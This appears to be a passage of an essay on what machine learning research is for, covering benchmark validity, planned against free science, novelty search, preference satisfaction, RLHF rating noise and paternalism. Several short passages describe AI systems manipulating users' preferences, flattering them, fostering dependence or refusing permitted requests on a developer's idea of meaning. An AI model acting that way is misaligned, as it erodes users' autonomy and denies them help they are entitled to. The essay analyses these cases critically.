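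Markus and colleagues also found a change in who raises these questions. In 2014, teams with social scientists or humanists wrote 25.7% of the sentences that the classifier marked as societal, but by 2024 their share had fallen to 3.8%. The share written by teams of only computer scientists rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. Social scientists may be publishing in their own journals instead, which the study did not cover. But even with a division of labour, the two groups need a way to exchange what they know, and joint technical papers have become a less important one.

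The results of a second automated study match the older coding on the technical values. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, classified 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and found that fields such as computer vision emphasise performance, generalizability and novelty. This adds only modest support, because Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods favour values that are easy to spot in the wording, and an abstract has little room for any others.

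### Which methods a benchmark favours

The qualities a benchmark rewards are better evidence about neutrality than what authors write. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) examine the rise of neural networks after 2012 and ask why the ImageNet contest had such an effect. Neural networks had already won four computer vision competitions between May 2011 and September 2012 without transforming the field. ImageNet differed in size from its main predecessor, PASCAL VOC. In 2010, PASCAL VOC had 20 classes and 19,737 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images, about 74 times as many.

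The size of the dataset matters because methods improve with data at different rates. Suppose method A gets 70% of answers right after training on 1,000 examples and 75% after a million, while method B gets 55% and then 90%. A will win on a benchmark with 1,000 training examples, and B will win on one with a million. Both results are correct, so whoever chooses the size of the dataset also chooses the winner, perhaps without meaning to. After B has won for a few years, people will build the hardware and software it needs. This is why Dotan and Milli call the rise of a type of model self-reinforcing.

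They then give social reasons for preferring methods that need less data and computing power. Methods that need a lot of both favour organisations that can afford them, use more energy, and give companies a reason to collect personal information. A person who cares about privacy could reasonably want progress measured on small datasets. So choosing a benchmark that ignores how much data and computing power a method uses already means judging that these concerns matter less than accuracy.

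This is a good argument against calling any single benchmark neutral, but its practical consequences are more limited than they may seem. Benchmark designers could cap the data, lower scores for using more computing, or run a small-data contest next to the large one. The researchers who emphasized data and computing after ImageNet were also largely right about what would work. In 2020, Dotan and Milli listed logical and causal reasoning among the areas where neural networks did less well, but systems built on neural networks have since solved extremely hard mathematics problems. Still, the researchers who favored this approach had not decided, and perhaps had not asked, whether the concentration of resources was worth it.

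Kalaitzidis (2026) makes a more radical objection in *The Evaluation Trap*. He thinks the target itself can move, whereas Goodhart's law describes a proxy that drifts away from a fixed target under pressure. Researchers begin with a rich idea, such as learning on one's own. They build a test for the part they can score, treat success on it as evidence of the whole ability, and design systems to do well on it. Eventually "learning on one's own" comes to mean whatever the test detects, so researchers can no longer notice a gap between the test and the target.

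He proposes an audit in which the auditor first states the claim about the ability, then identifies the theory behind it, works out what a system would need if the theory were true, and asks whether the test could tell such a system from one that reached the same score by a simpler route. His worked example is a 2026 proposal for machines that learn autonomously from the world. He argues that although the proposal calls for a new kind of learner, a system could satisfy its measures, such as the number of trials needed to reach a set standard, through massive training beforehand.

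The argument is conceptual, with one worked case and no experiment. It matters little to a journalist who just needs an interview transcribed, but a hospital that relies on a system in untested conditions has good reason to care how the system works, because the simpler method may fail there. Kalaitzidis says it would count against his argument if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions as well as the criteria from his audit do. The ImageNet retest is some evidence in favour of ordinary benchmarks, although its new photographs were collected by the old procedure and so hardly count as new conditions.

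### Benchmarks that wear out or turn out to be wrong

If a test fully defined what it was meant to measure, nobody could discover that it was faulty. Researchers discovered faults in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. It gives a model a reported problem from a real software project and runs tests on the model's repair. In an audit published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

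The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. The true number may be higher, because the auditors looked only at difficult problems. Even 16% is enough to make comparisons near the top unreliable. A perfect programmer could lose up to 16 points for correct work, while a model that remembered the original repairs from its training data would lose none. If one system scores 80% and another 88%, the second might be more skilled, or it might only have memorized more of the repairs.

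The audit counts against the strong version of Kalaitzidis's argument. To call a test flawed, the auditors needed an idea of a correct repair that did not depend on that test. But this is easy in programming, where people can read a repair and run it. An auditor of a test for "helpfulness" or "understanding" would have much less to check the test against.

Good tests also stop being useful quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI issued a corrected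 set in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language model benchmarks which found that saturation is now normal, and they add that the field usually responds by building another benchmark. They also cite evidence that undisclosed private testing has helped a handful of companies on a public leaderboard, which weakens the claim that rivals compete on equal terms.

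A defender can fairly call saturation a success, because the competitors have completed the task and the field can move on. But someone then has to choose another task. While MNIST and ImageNet lasted for years, most researchers could treat that choice as settled. If an important benchmark lasts little more than a year, someone has to decide repeatedly what the field should try to do next. That makes it harder to say that researchers leave such decisions to society.

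### Polanyi against Bernal

Perhaps, though, people should not try to decide what research is for at all. This view comes from an older dispute about planned science. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued that society should organise science to meet human needs, and that existing arrangements wasted much of science's power. He was a Marxist who admired Soviet planning, but he accepted that a research plan had to be flexible and leave room for fundamental work.

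The chemist Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that central direction would ruin science. He compared scientists to people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever one person fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Nobody could give them useful orders, because each move depends on moves that no one has made yet. If a director had to approve every piece, the group could work only as fast as the director.

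Polanyi thought the practical benefits of science were even harder to foresee than its discoveries. He recalled that in January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded that July. The story supports Polanyi's view of prediction, since two very well-informed people failed at it. It also supports Bernal, because the bomb came from a huge programme with a single stated purpose. Planning worked once scientists knew roughly what was possible, but in 1905 no planner who wanted to release energy from atoms could have known to fund research on the motion of light.

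Polanyi also wanted research to meet standards. He expected scientists to judge one another's work for its plausibility, importance and originality, and to direct money and posts accordingly. Benchmark contests resemble his jigsaw in that competitors watch one another's published work and build on it, but in a contest somebody has already decided which part of the puzzle matters. Gupta's proposal also differs from the planning that Polanyi feared, because researchers would state their own purposes rather than take orders from a central body. It would come closer to such planning if funders began to accept some stated purposes and reject others.

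### A maze in which the direct route fails

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a version of Polanyi's point in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Such a program scores a population of networks, breeds from the best scorers with small random changes, and repeats. The conventional score measured how close the robot was to the exit when time ran out.

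Their harder maze was deceptive. The exit was fairly near the start, but walls stood in between, and the only route first led away from it. A robot that drove towards the exit and got stuck against a wall scored better than one that had started along the right route, so the program kept breeding robots that got stuck.

Novelty search ignores the exit. It scores a robot by how far its final position lies from the final positions of others:

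ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is where the robot ended up, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end points among the current population and an archive of earlier novel ones. Suppose that most robots are stuck at a wall 10 units from the exit, each about 1 unit from its nearest neighbours. One robot has reached a corner 60 units from the exit, where its nearest neighbours are 25 units away on average. The conventional score ranks the robots at the wall higher because they are closer to the exit, while novelty search ranks the robot in the corner higher because it is farther from its neighbours. Once several of its descendants have reached the same corner, that corner stops being novel and the search spreads further.

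Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on the harder maze. In 39 runs, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit. Choosing parents by the conventional score, which measured progress towards the goal, succeeded in 3 runs. Choosing them at random succeeded in 4, so the conventional score was no better than random choice.

This striking result depends on the maze. The outer walls left fairly few places for a robot to end up, so a program that kept trying new ones was likely to find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could wander off, both methods failed in nearly every run. Science is much more like the open maze, since there are endless new things to find that nobody needs. The experimenters also still used the goal to judge the outcome, though not to steer the search. They could not have counted successes without knowing where the exit was.

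The experiment is a stronger argument against leaderboards than against stated purposes. Like a leaderboard, the distance to the exit scored every attempt on one scale and rewarded whichever was ahead. Recht makes the comparison himself in his commentary on Donoho, in a passage that Lotfi and colleagues quote. He likens machine learning to a huge evolutionary program that pursues the goals hill climbing can reach and neglects the rest. A Purpose Statement states a goal but does not rank every project each week by how close it seems to be. Anyone who defends free inquiry on Polanyi's grounds should therefore worry more about the common task framework than about Gupta.

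### Ideas that found another use

Lotfi and colleagues apply the argument to machine learning using the biological concept of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Lotfi and colleagues argue that ideas develop in the same way, and that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by driving out ideas before their second use appears. Lehman co-wrote the essay and also worked on the maze experiment, so the two are not independent evidence.

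| Idea or tool | First use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-mode automatic differentiation | Analysing rounding errors | Training neural networks (backpropagation) |
| Graphics processors | Drawing images in real time | Training large neural networks |
| U-Net, a network design | Outlining structures in biomedical images | Generating pictures by removing noise |
| Attention, a way to weigh parts of an input | Machine translation | Language models and predicting protein structure |

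Backpropagation, in the first row, has an especially long history. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the mathematics in his 1970 Finnish master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied related techniques to training networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, while trying to forecast politics. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized the method in 1986. No benchmark in 1970 could have rewarded Linnainmaa's work for its later use in building language models.

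But all the work in the table began with a purpose. Linnainmaa wanted to understand rounding errors, and the designers of U-Net wanted to help analyse medical images. Exaptation by definition requires a first function. These cases show that people were wrong, or at least very incomplete, about what their work would be good for, but not that having a purpose held the work back. Any of these researchers could have written an honest Purpose Statement. The statement would do harm if a funder stopped supporting a project because it no longer served its original stated purpose. Riemann's non-Euclidean geometry of 1854, which Lotfi and colleagues cite, is a better example for defenders of pure curiosity, because it had no physical application until general relativity used it sixty years later.

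The evidence that benchmarks drive out good ideas is suggestive. Around 2000, support vector machines, a rival method, looked stronger than neural networks on the tests of the time, and most researchers switched to them. Neural approaches to translation existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for years. Newcomers had to introduce an idea and also beat systems that others had spent years tuning. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually showed neural translation to be better. It may also have been weaker at first, since the computers and data it needed did not exist yet. Another of their examples suggests that a good idea can be published without beating existing methods. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, claimed no superiority over those methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference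 accepted it.

They also face the objection that nobody can count the ideas that disappeared. They answer that conservationists protect species without knowing which will prove essential, and that researchers can at least observe the variety of topics, which a study of 110,000 papers found to have stagnated. They admit that computing costs and industrial organisation also contribute to the stagnation. The comparison with conservation is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much protection to provide. For every thesis like Linnainmaa's, there may be hundreds that nobody ever needed, and a list of successes omits them.

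### Keeping more kinds of work alive

One remedy that Lotfi and colleagues suggest is to stop averaging. Reviewers usually combine several criteria into a single ranking. Suppose that a conference has two places and three papers, with scores out of 10:

| Paper | Novelty | Benchmark result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Ranked by average score, C comes first, and A and B tie for second. If the conference instead takes the best paper on each criterion, it accepts A and B. The field then gets one unusual idea and one system that works very well, but loses a paper that was fairly good at both. This trade is sensible if the field can later combine A's idea with B's engineering, but bad if C was the only paper that anybody could use. Lotfi and colleagues would also choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit, and would protect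 work for a limited period and then check what became of it.

Diaz-Rodriguez would have reviewers judge a single paper by whether the pattern its idea predicts, which he calls the idea's "signature", appears in real systems. In his hypothetical example, the idea is that language models stick to the topic of a prompt more closely as the prompt gets longer, and the signature is a similarity between prompt and output that rises with prompt length. The experiment would cut text from 200 private documents into prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and give these to several models that use attention and to an older kind of network that does not. If the similarity stayed flat or fell in the attention models, the idea would be wrong.

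A reviewer today might ask why the study stopped at 200 tokens or didn't improve a score on a standard test. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that a larger experiment would cost more without revealing more about the mechanism, and would exclude researchers with little money. He answers the worry about self-serving tests with negative controls, such as the older network in this study. Controls help rule out accidental causes, but they don't stop a researcher from trying ten signatures and reporting the one that appeared. The method would be more convincing if researchers had to publish the signature before running the experiment.

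His proposal shows that research can have a demanding standard of success without a leaderboard or a beneficiary. It also means that defenders of explicit purposes have to count understanding as a purpose in its own right. Otherwise a researcher would have to justify the topic study by inventing some distant benefit to patients or pupils, and readers would learn nothing true from that justification.

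### Whether several purposes narrow research less than one score

In principle, a list of purposes should narrow research less than a single score does, because a project can survive by serving any one of the purposes instead of having to rank near the top of a leaderboard. In a maze with exits in four corners, for example, a robot that is hopeless at reaching the northern exit may be the closest to the eastern one, so the program keeps it, and its descendants may later find the way north. Lotfi and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers already use "quality diversity" algorithms, which maintain many different kinds of good solution because pursuing one objective converges too quickly.

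The advantage could easily disappear in practice. If reviewers marked each Purpose Statement for expected benefit and added that mark to the others, they would again produce a single ranking, partly based on a measure less reliable than test accuracy. Authors would soon learn which purposes scored well and write those. Linnainmaa's thesis would have earned a poor mark for social benefit in 1970, and Riemann's geometry would have earned a worse one. A short list of approved purposes might even exclude more work than a benchmark does, because anyone with a working method can enter a leaderboard, however odd their reasons for developing it.

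No one seems to have compared the two arrangements directly, so the answer has to rest on how people would use the statements of purpose. A stated purpose probably does little to restrict discovery if it explains the project to outsiders, if researchers can change it when the work leads somewhere else, and if simply understanding something counts as a purpose. It restricts discovery a great deal if it becomes a forecast that researchers have to meet. Such a forecast would harm basic research more than work that is close to use, such as the mathematics tutor.

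The failures in Lehman and Stanley's open maze suggest a more modest role for purpose in guiding research. In related work, they gave novelty search a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze. A robot that failed the criterion could not reproduce, however unusual its behaviour, but the search was otherwise unrestricted. A minimal criterion for research would rule out unacceptable outcomes without specifying a purpose for all the work.

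## The case for preventing harm and satisfying preferences

Some people think machine learning researchers should aim only to prevent serious harm and otherwise help people get what they want. These goals leave it almost entirely to each person to decide what a good life is.

Some developers already write this view into their models' instructions. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training language models from a written specification, includes a principle that the model should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. If a request carries risks that the user may have missed, the model should explain them and then respect the user's choice. It should lean towards helping unless the conduct is genuinely harmful. Thinking Machines applies similar thinking to its research agenda in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, where it promises tools that let people adapt models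 to their own needs, even by retraining them, so that users supply much of the purpose themselves.

### Why thin goals might be enough

People who disagree about how to live can still agree that nobody should be poisoned or blackmailed. *Positive Alignment*, which argues for more ambitious goals, concedes that harm prevention has clearer and more broadly agreed criteria for success. It reports that models' refusal rate for harmful requests rose from almost zero in the first large language models to more than 97%. That figure is a proxy too, since a model that refused everything would score 100%, but few measures of human flourishing are nearly as easy to check. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) expect people to agree on norms for an AI system far more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

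Thin goals, such as preventing harm and satisfying preferences, also give developers fewer excuses to overrule people. A developer with a theory of the good life has a reason to refuse any request that conflicts with it. *SIGMA* justifies restraint on the grounds that users, unlike the model, have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

People's choices are also evidence that any theory of purpose has to explain. Suppose a researcher thinks a meaningful life requires ambitious projects, but thousands of healthy, well-informed retirees with money spend their days fishing. The researcher can insist that they are all mistaken, but needs some reason besides the theory itself. If theories of purpose aren't checked against people's choices, they could end up describing what their authors enjoy.

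The last argument is about how to use scarce effort. If a year of an engineer's work cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people by one in a million, it saves ten lives on average. Few improvements to a video feed could do as much good. The argument is strong for researchers whose work can reduce such dangers, although nobody can directly measure a change of one in a million. It gives less guidance to the field as a whole, because a specialist in speech recognition may have little to contribute to preventing a biological attack, and the thousandth person working on a danger probably adds less than the first. Researchers who stay in other areas still need something to aim at, so the thin view depends heavily on its second goal, satisfying preferences.

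### What choices reveal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the most thorough case against that goal. They describe a common "preferentist" approach, which treats human behaviour as an attempt to maximise the satisfaction of preferences and asks AI systems to maximise it too. Systems that learn from behaviour often use this model of a person choosing between options:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and E[U(c)] is how much they expect to value it. The number β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

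Suppose that a woman picks salad over chips at 73% of her lunches. The model fits equally well if β is 1 and she values salad one unit more, or if β is −1 and she values chips one unit more but systematically picks what she likes less. The second explanation is absurd, but observing more lunches would not rule it out. That requires an assumption about how people think.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. Someone who defends satisfying preferences can easily accept it, though it means that people's choices are evidence of what they prefer only when combined with a theory of how they choose.

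A correct ranking would still omit the reasons behind it. If a father prefers one school to another, he may like its music teaching or its distance from home. Either reason leads to the same choice today, but they could lead to different choices if the family moved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling decisions in stages. People judge the options by several values, try to combine those judgments into one ordering, and then act. Sometimes the second stage fails and leaves a gap in the ordering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward works well enough where people readily make trade-offs, as in buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where the trade-off might be between correctness and length. That is reasonable for a single answer, but it is much harder to weigh finishing tonight's problems against learning to solve them without help.

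Preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence on this and sorts preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The layers often conflict. People who plan to wait for a larger, later reward tend to take a smaller one once it is within reach. Choosing something can also make people like it more, mostly when their original preference was weak. A developer who promises to satisfy preferences still has to say which layer counts, and at what time.

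A service that satisfies people's preferences can also change them. Suppose that a viewer asks for ten videos a day, six documentaries and four short clips. The service has every clip but only half the documentaries, so it satisfies seven of the ten requests. It promotes clips for several months, after which the viewer asks for two documentaries and eight clips. The service now satisfies nine of the ten requests, although it has added no documentaries. *Constructive Alignment* makes the general point that satisfied preferences don't show whether a system respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find a similar incentive in assistants that maximise reward across many tasks, since these assistants gain by persuading users to ask for things that are easier to provide.

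Defenders of preference satisfaction often reply that systems should satisfy informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This helps when someone is mistaken about a fact. It helps much less with the viewer, who knows exactly what the clips are like and now enjoys them. To decide whether the change was acceptable, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the viewer's preferences, either before or after the change.

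Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base that standard on the system's role. They suggest that a good assistant stays uncertain about what its user values, and in a hard choice helps the user understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It may put the user's lasting values ahead of an immediate request, but it does not manipulate those values. It may also refuse to harm other people. They compare this limit to John Stuart Mill's harm principle of 1859, under which society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

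The proposal departs less from thin goals than the criticism might suggest. It treats preferences as evidence of what people value rather than as the target, but the assistant still has no theory of how its user should live. A defender of thin goals could adopt most of the proposal and give up only the claim that satisfying preferences is the measure of success.

### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

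In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the ratings that developers collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) express preferences at all. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, then give different answers months later.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which one person had often rated several very similar items on a 100-point scale. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By that standard 20% of the pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 36% of those in PluriHarms. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the same person had rated exactly the same text more than once:

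| What the inconsistency suggests | Share of the 44 cases | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (a "non-attitude") | 57% | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" |
| A preference made up on the spot | 32% | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| A misread or confusing task | 9% | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
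| A real but unsettled view | 2% | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

The 57% is a share of cases chosen because they were inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended partly on content. A changed score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because people have little reason to prefer one greeting to another. Still, a developer who had collected only one of the three scores for "Hi there!" couldn't have told that it meant nothing.

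The consequences are more serious for judgments of harm. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. On average, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower than the more consistent half. With the small groups of raters typical of RLHF, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. For example, if three of five raters call a request harmless and the developer drops two of those three for inconsistency, the remaining raters judge it harmful by two to one.

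It is less certain whether the new verdicts are better. Part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale. Someone who rates every request at 95 or above can never give two ratings 15 points apart, so a filter for consistency keeps the most severe raters whether or not they thought harder. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the models trained on such ratings. They did find that the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, which suggests that the raters were not just careless.

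People may still have preferences about their own lives despite this evidence. A paid rater scoring a greeting has nothing at stake, unlike someone deciding whether to change jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that most such ratings are judgments about whether an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness, rather than statements of what the rater wants. The evidence counts more against using these ratings to learn what people want than against the aim of satisfying their preferences.

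When two harmful requests differed only in wording, 71% of the paired ratings stayed within 15 points of each other. That is reasonably stable, but in the other 29%, rewording the request moved the same person's rating of harm by more than 15 points, which also weakens the claim that harm is the easy part.

### What harm prevention leaves untreated

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as harm, preventing it might not be enough. *Positive Alignment*, by researchers from several universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares current safety work to psychology before it began to study well-being. Psychologists had learned to diagnose and treat illness, but they could not learn what a good life was from measures of illness. In the same way, the paper argues, safety work gives AI a "floor without ceiling". A model can satisfy every prohibition and still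 flatter its users, distract them or weaken their ability to judge for themselves. Developers can add a new prohibition for each problem, but often only after the problem has done damage.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) applies the same criticism to emotional support, arguing that a model can be safe, and even careful about mental health, while its developers optimise it for short-term engagement. For example, a companion program might give a lonely man kind replies for two hours every night. None of the replies is dangerous, and he always wants to continue, but after a year he has stopped calling his friends.

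*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes a pattern that neither thin goal rules out. In exchanges of about ten to more than two hundred messages, users asked a model to rule on their spending, dating, careers and drug use. They asked "is this okay" and "am I doing the right thing", and the model told them what they should and must do. Many adopted its verdicts as their own standards without reasoning further. The model could give users what they asked for without breaking any rule about dangerous content. The pattern alone doesn't establish that they ended up worse off, since some people decide better with a firm adviser. But it does show that people can ask for something that reduces their autonomy, and a developer who only satisfies requests and blocks obvious dangers will provide it.

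Someone who favours thin goals can answer that losing autonomy is itself a harm. The list of safety categories in *Positive Alignment* supports this answer, because it includes manipulation and autonomy, with examples such as subliminal influence and deceptive persuasion. Mitelut and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-Aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*, likewise treat manipulating people's intentions as a way AI can harm them. But the examples in the safety list mostly involve users who are unaware of what the system is doing. Harm prevention would have to go further than it usually does to cover users who knowingly ask a model to run their lives.

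There is also little evidence that *Positive Alignment*'s remedy would work. The paper suggests that training models towards human flourishing may prevent problems such as flattery. It supports this mainly by analogy with studies in which positive psychology reduced patients' symptoms, but those results may not apply to models.

### Whether harm needs an account of a good life

Something harms a person, on a common definition, if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Applying this definition requires some idea of what makes a life go worse. A man might let a model choose his job, his meals and his friends, and be happier for it. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure will see no harm in this, but someone who thinks people should direct their own lives will see a great deal.

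*Positive Alignment* argues that the language of safety hides judgments about what counts as harm. Few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help a farmer run a factory farm more efficiently. Whether that counts as assisting harm depends on how much animal suffering matters, and no neutral definition of safety can settle that question.

Defenders can reply that they need only part of an account of the good life, just as a doctor can set a broken leg without a theory of ideal health. Blindness, poisoning and fraud get in the way of almost anything a person might want to do, so people with very different ideas of a good life can agree that these are harms. Where those ideas differ, defenders leave the decision to the person concerned. This position isn't strictly neutral, since it relies on values that many people share, but it requires far less agreement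 than a full theory of purpose.

The reply is convincing for poisons and fraud. It is much less useful for a video feed, a companion program or the man who has handed over his decisions, because different ideas of a good life disagree about these cases. Harm prevention can cover them only by adopting agency as a value, which is also central to Gupta's proposal. If it leaves them out, it offers little guidance on many of the products that made people ask what machine learning is for.

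The two positions would still differ over people who never had much agency to lose. If an agreeable tutor teaches a pupil no algebra, she is no worse at algebra than before. Under a harm standard, the tutor would be at fault only if her missed chance to learn counted as an injury, and the standard would then amount to a requirement to do good. The preference half of the thin view deals with her case better, but only if her wish to pass the course takes priority over her wish to see the answer.

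### Paternalism and self-chosen projects

Giving one of the schoolgirl's wishes priority looks like paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choices for their own good. This is easier to defend for a child than for an adult, because schools routinely make such decisions for children. The objection to stated purposes is that developers would treat adults the same way. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* adds the practical concern that people who feel pushed tend to resist, so heavy-handed guidance may not achieve its aim.

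Gupta's ideal of self-chosen life projects seems designed to avoid the objection, since it lets each person choose their own project. It succeeds when people have said what they are trying to do. Suppose a novelist tells her writing assistant in January to refuse any request to write a chapter, because she wants the book to be her own work. In March, tired and behind schedule, she asks for a chapter. If the assistant refuses, it is enforcing her rule. *Positive Alignment* calls this consented guidance and contrasts it with imposition, in which someone else defines the user's higher goals. She should presumably be able to cancel the rule, perhaps after a day's delay, because otherwise it would bind her for good.

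A second novelist has never given any such instruction. If the assistant refuses to write a chapter for him because writing it himself would be more meaningful, it is acting on its developer's idea of how a writer should live. The word "meaningful" in Gupta's definition makes this mistake more likely. To avoid it, a developer can have the assistant ask the novelist what he wants from the book and then help him whatever he answers.

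The ideal has more trouble accommodating people who choose to be led. A woman may join a strict religious order, or ask a model to plan her days because she finds decisions exhausting. If her choice counts as a self-chosen project, the ideal allows the kind of dependence that *Who's in Charge?* describes, and if it doesn't, someone else has overruled her in the name of her own agency. Her upbringing may also have shaped her choice, because people often learn to want only what their circumstances allow. That is a good reason to make sure she knows of alternatives and can leave, but a poor reason for a stranger at a software company to decide that the wish isn't hers.

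A model can often do something milder than overrule a user. *Who's in Charge?* faults the model for issuing verdicts without directing users back to their own values. A model could first ask a user what she cares about, which takes her a minute and leaves the decision to her. It could still give her a plan for Tuesday if she wants one.

The objection is also weaker against a research agenda than against the behaviour of a single system. A researcher who builds a tool for independent study instead of a more absorbing feed has not restricted anybody. Engineers who tune a feed for engagement also steer people, so leaving purposes unstated doesn't protect users from being steered. But people would be restricted if conferences accepted only work that serves approved projects, or if one company built its idea of a meaningful life into a model that people couldn't easily replace. *Positive Alignment*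 reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. The paper would let users choose a system that simply follows instructions, and Gupta's ideal probably needs the same option. His ideal also needs a way to tell when a project is a person's own, because calling it "self-chosen" doesn't settle that.

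## What a model of human purpose has to specify

Gupta's phrase "self-chosen" is compatible with several different tests. For example, a fifteen-year-old might tell her AI mathematics tutor that she wants to be a vet, like her mother. To find out whether she chose this aim herself, the tutor's developers could check whether she would keep it after learning what the work involves, whether she had other careers open to her, or whether anybody had pushed her into it. She might pass one of these tests and fail another. The rest of Gupta's definition is just as open to interpretation.

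### Five matters to settle

A model of human purpose can guide a choice between research projects only if it settles at least these matters:

- Whose purposes count. A tutor could serve the pupil, her parents, her school or the taxpayers who fund it.
- Which ends count. Passing an examination, understanding algebra and enjoying algebra are different ends.
- How the ends rank or trade off when researchers can't have all of them.
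- Over what period the benefits and costs count.
- What evidence would lead people to revise the model.

The period over which results are measured can by itself determine which version of a system a researcher chooses. Suppose one version of the tutor raises marks by 8 points in June's examination and by 1 point a year later, while another raises them by 3 points in June and by 5 a year later. Two researchers who agree about everything else will choose different versions if one looks at June's results and the other at the following year's.

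A longer period also gives the pupil's preferences time to change, perhaps because of the tutor. Slides from NeurIPS describe Micah Carroll and colleagues' formal model of such changes, but they mention several definitions of alignment for it, so someone still has to decide whether the pupil's earlier or later preferences should be the standard. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks for similar detail about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides.

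Researchers who try to align AI with human values often leave these matters open or settle them without argument. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject, with two annotators for each, and recorded the papers' assumptions about values.

| Matter | Finding in the 94 papers | How often annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purposes | 91% named no specific group of people | 80% |
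| Which ends | 79% neither defined nor described values | 75% |
| How ends trade off | 87% maximised some measure of utility | 84% |
| Period | 53% treated values as unchanging | 51% |

The last row shows very little, because the annotators agreed only about half the time. The 87% depends a good deal on the sample. Smart and colleagues searched papers published up to 2024 that cited any of four famous papers. Three of those four were about training on human preferences or feedback, which maximises a reward by design. The finding on definitions is better supported, because *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, also found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

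Somebody's values enter the system even when nobody states those values. In one of the four founding papers, which Smart and colleagues quote, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

### Four philosophical accounts

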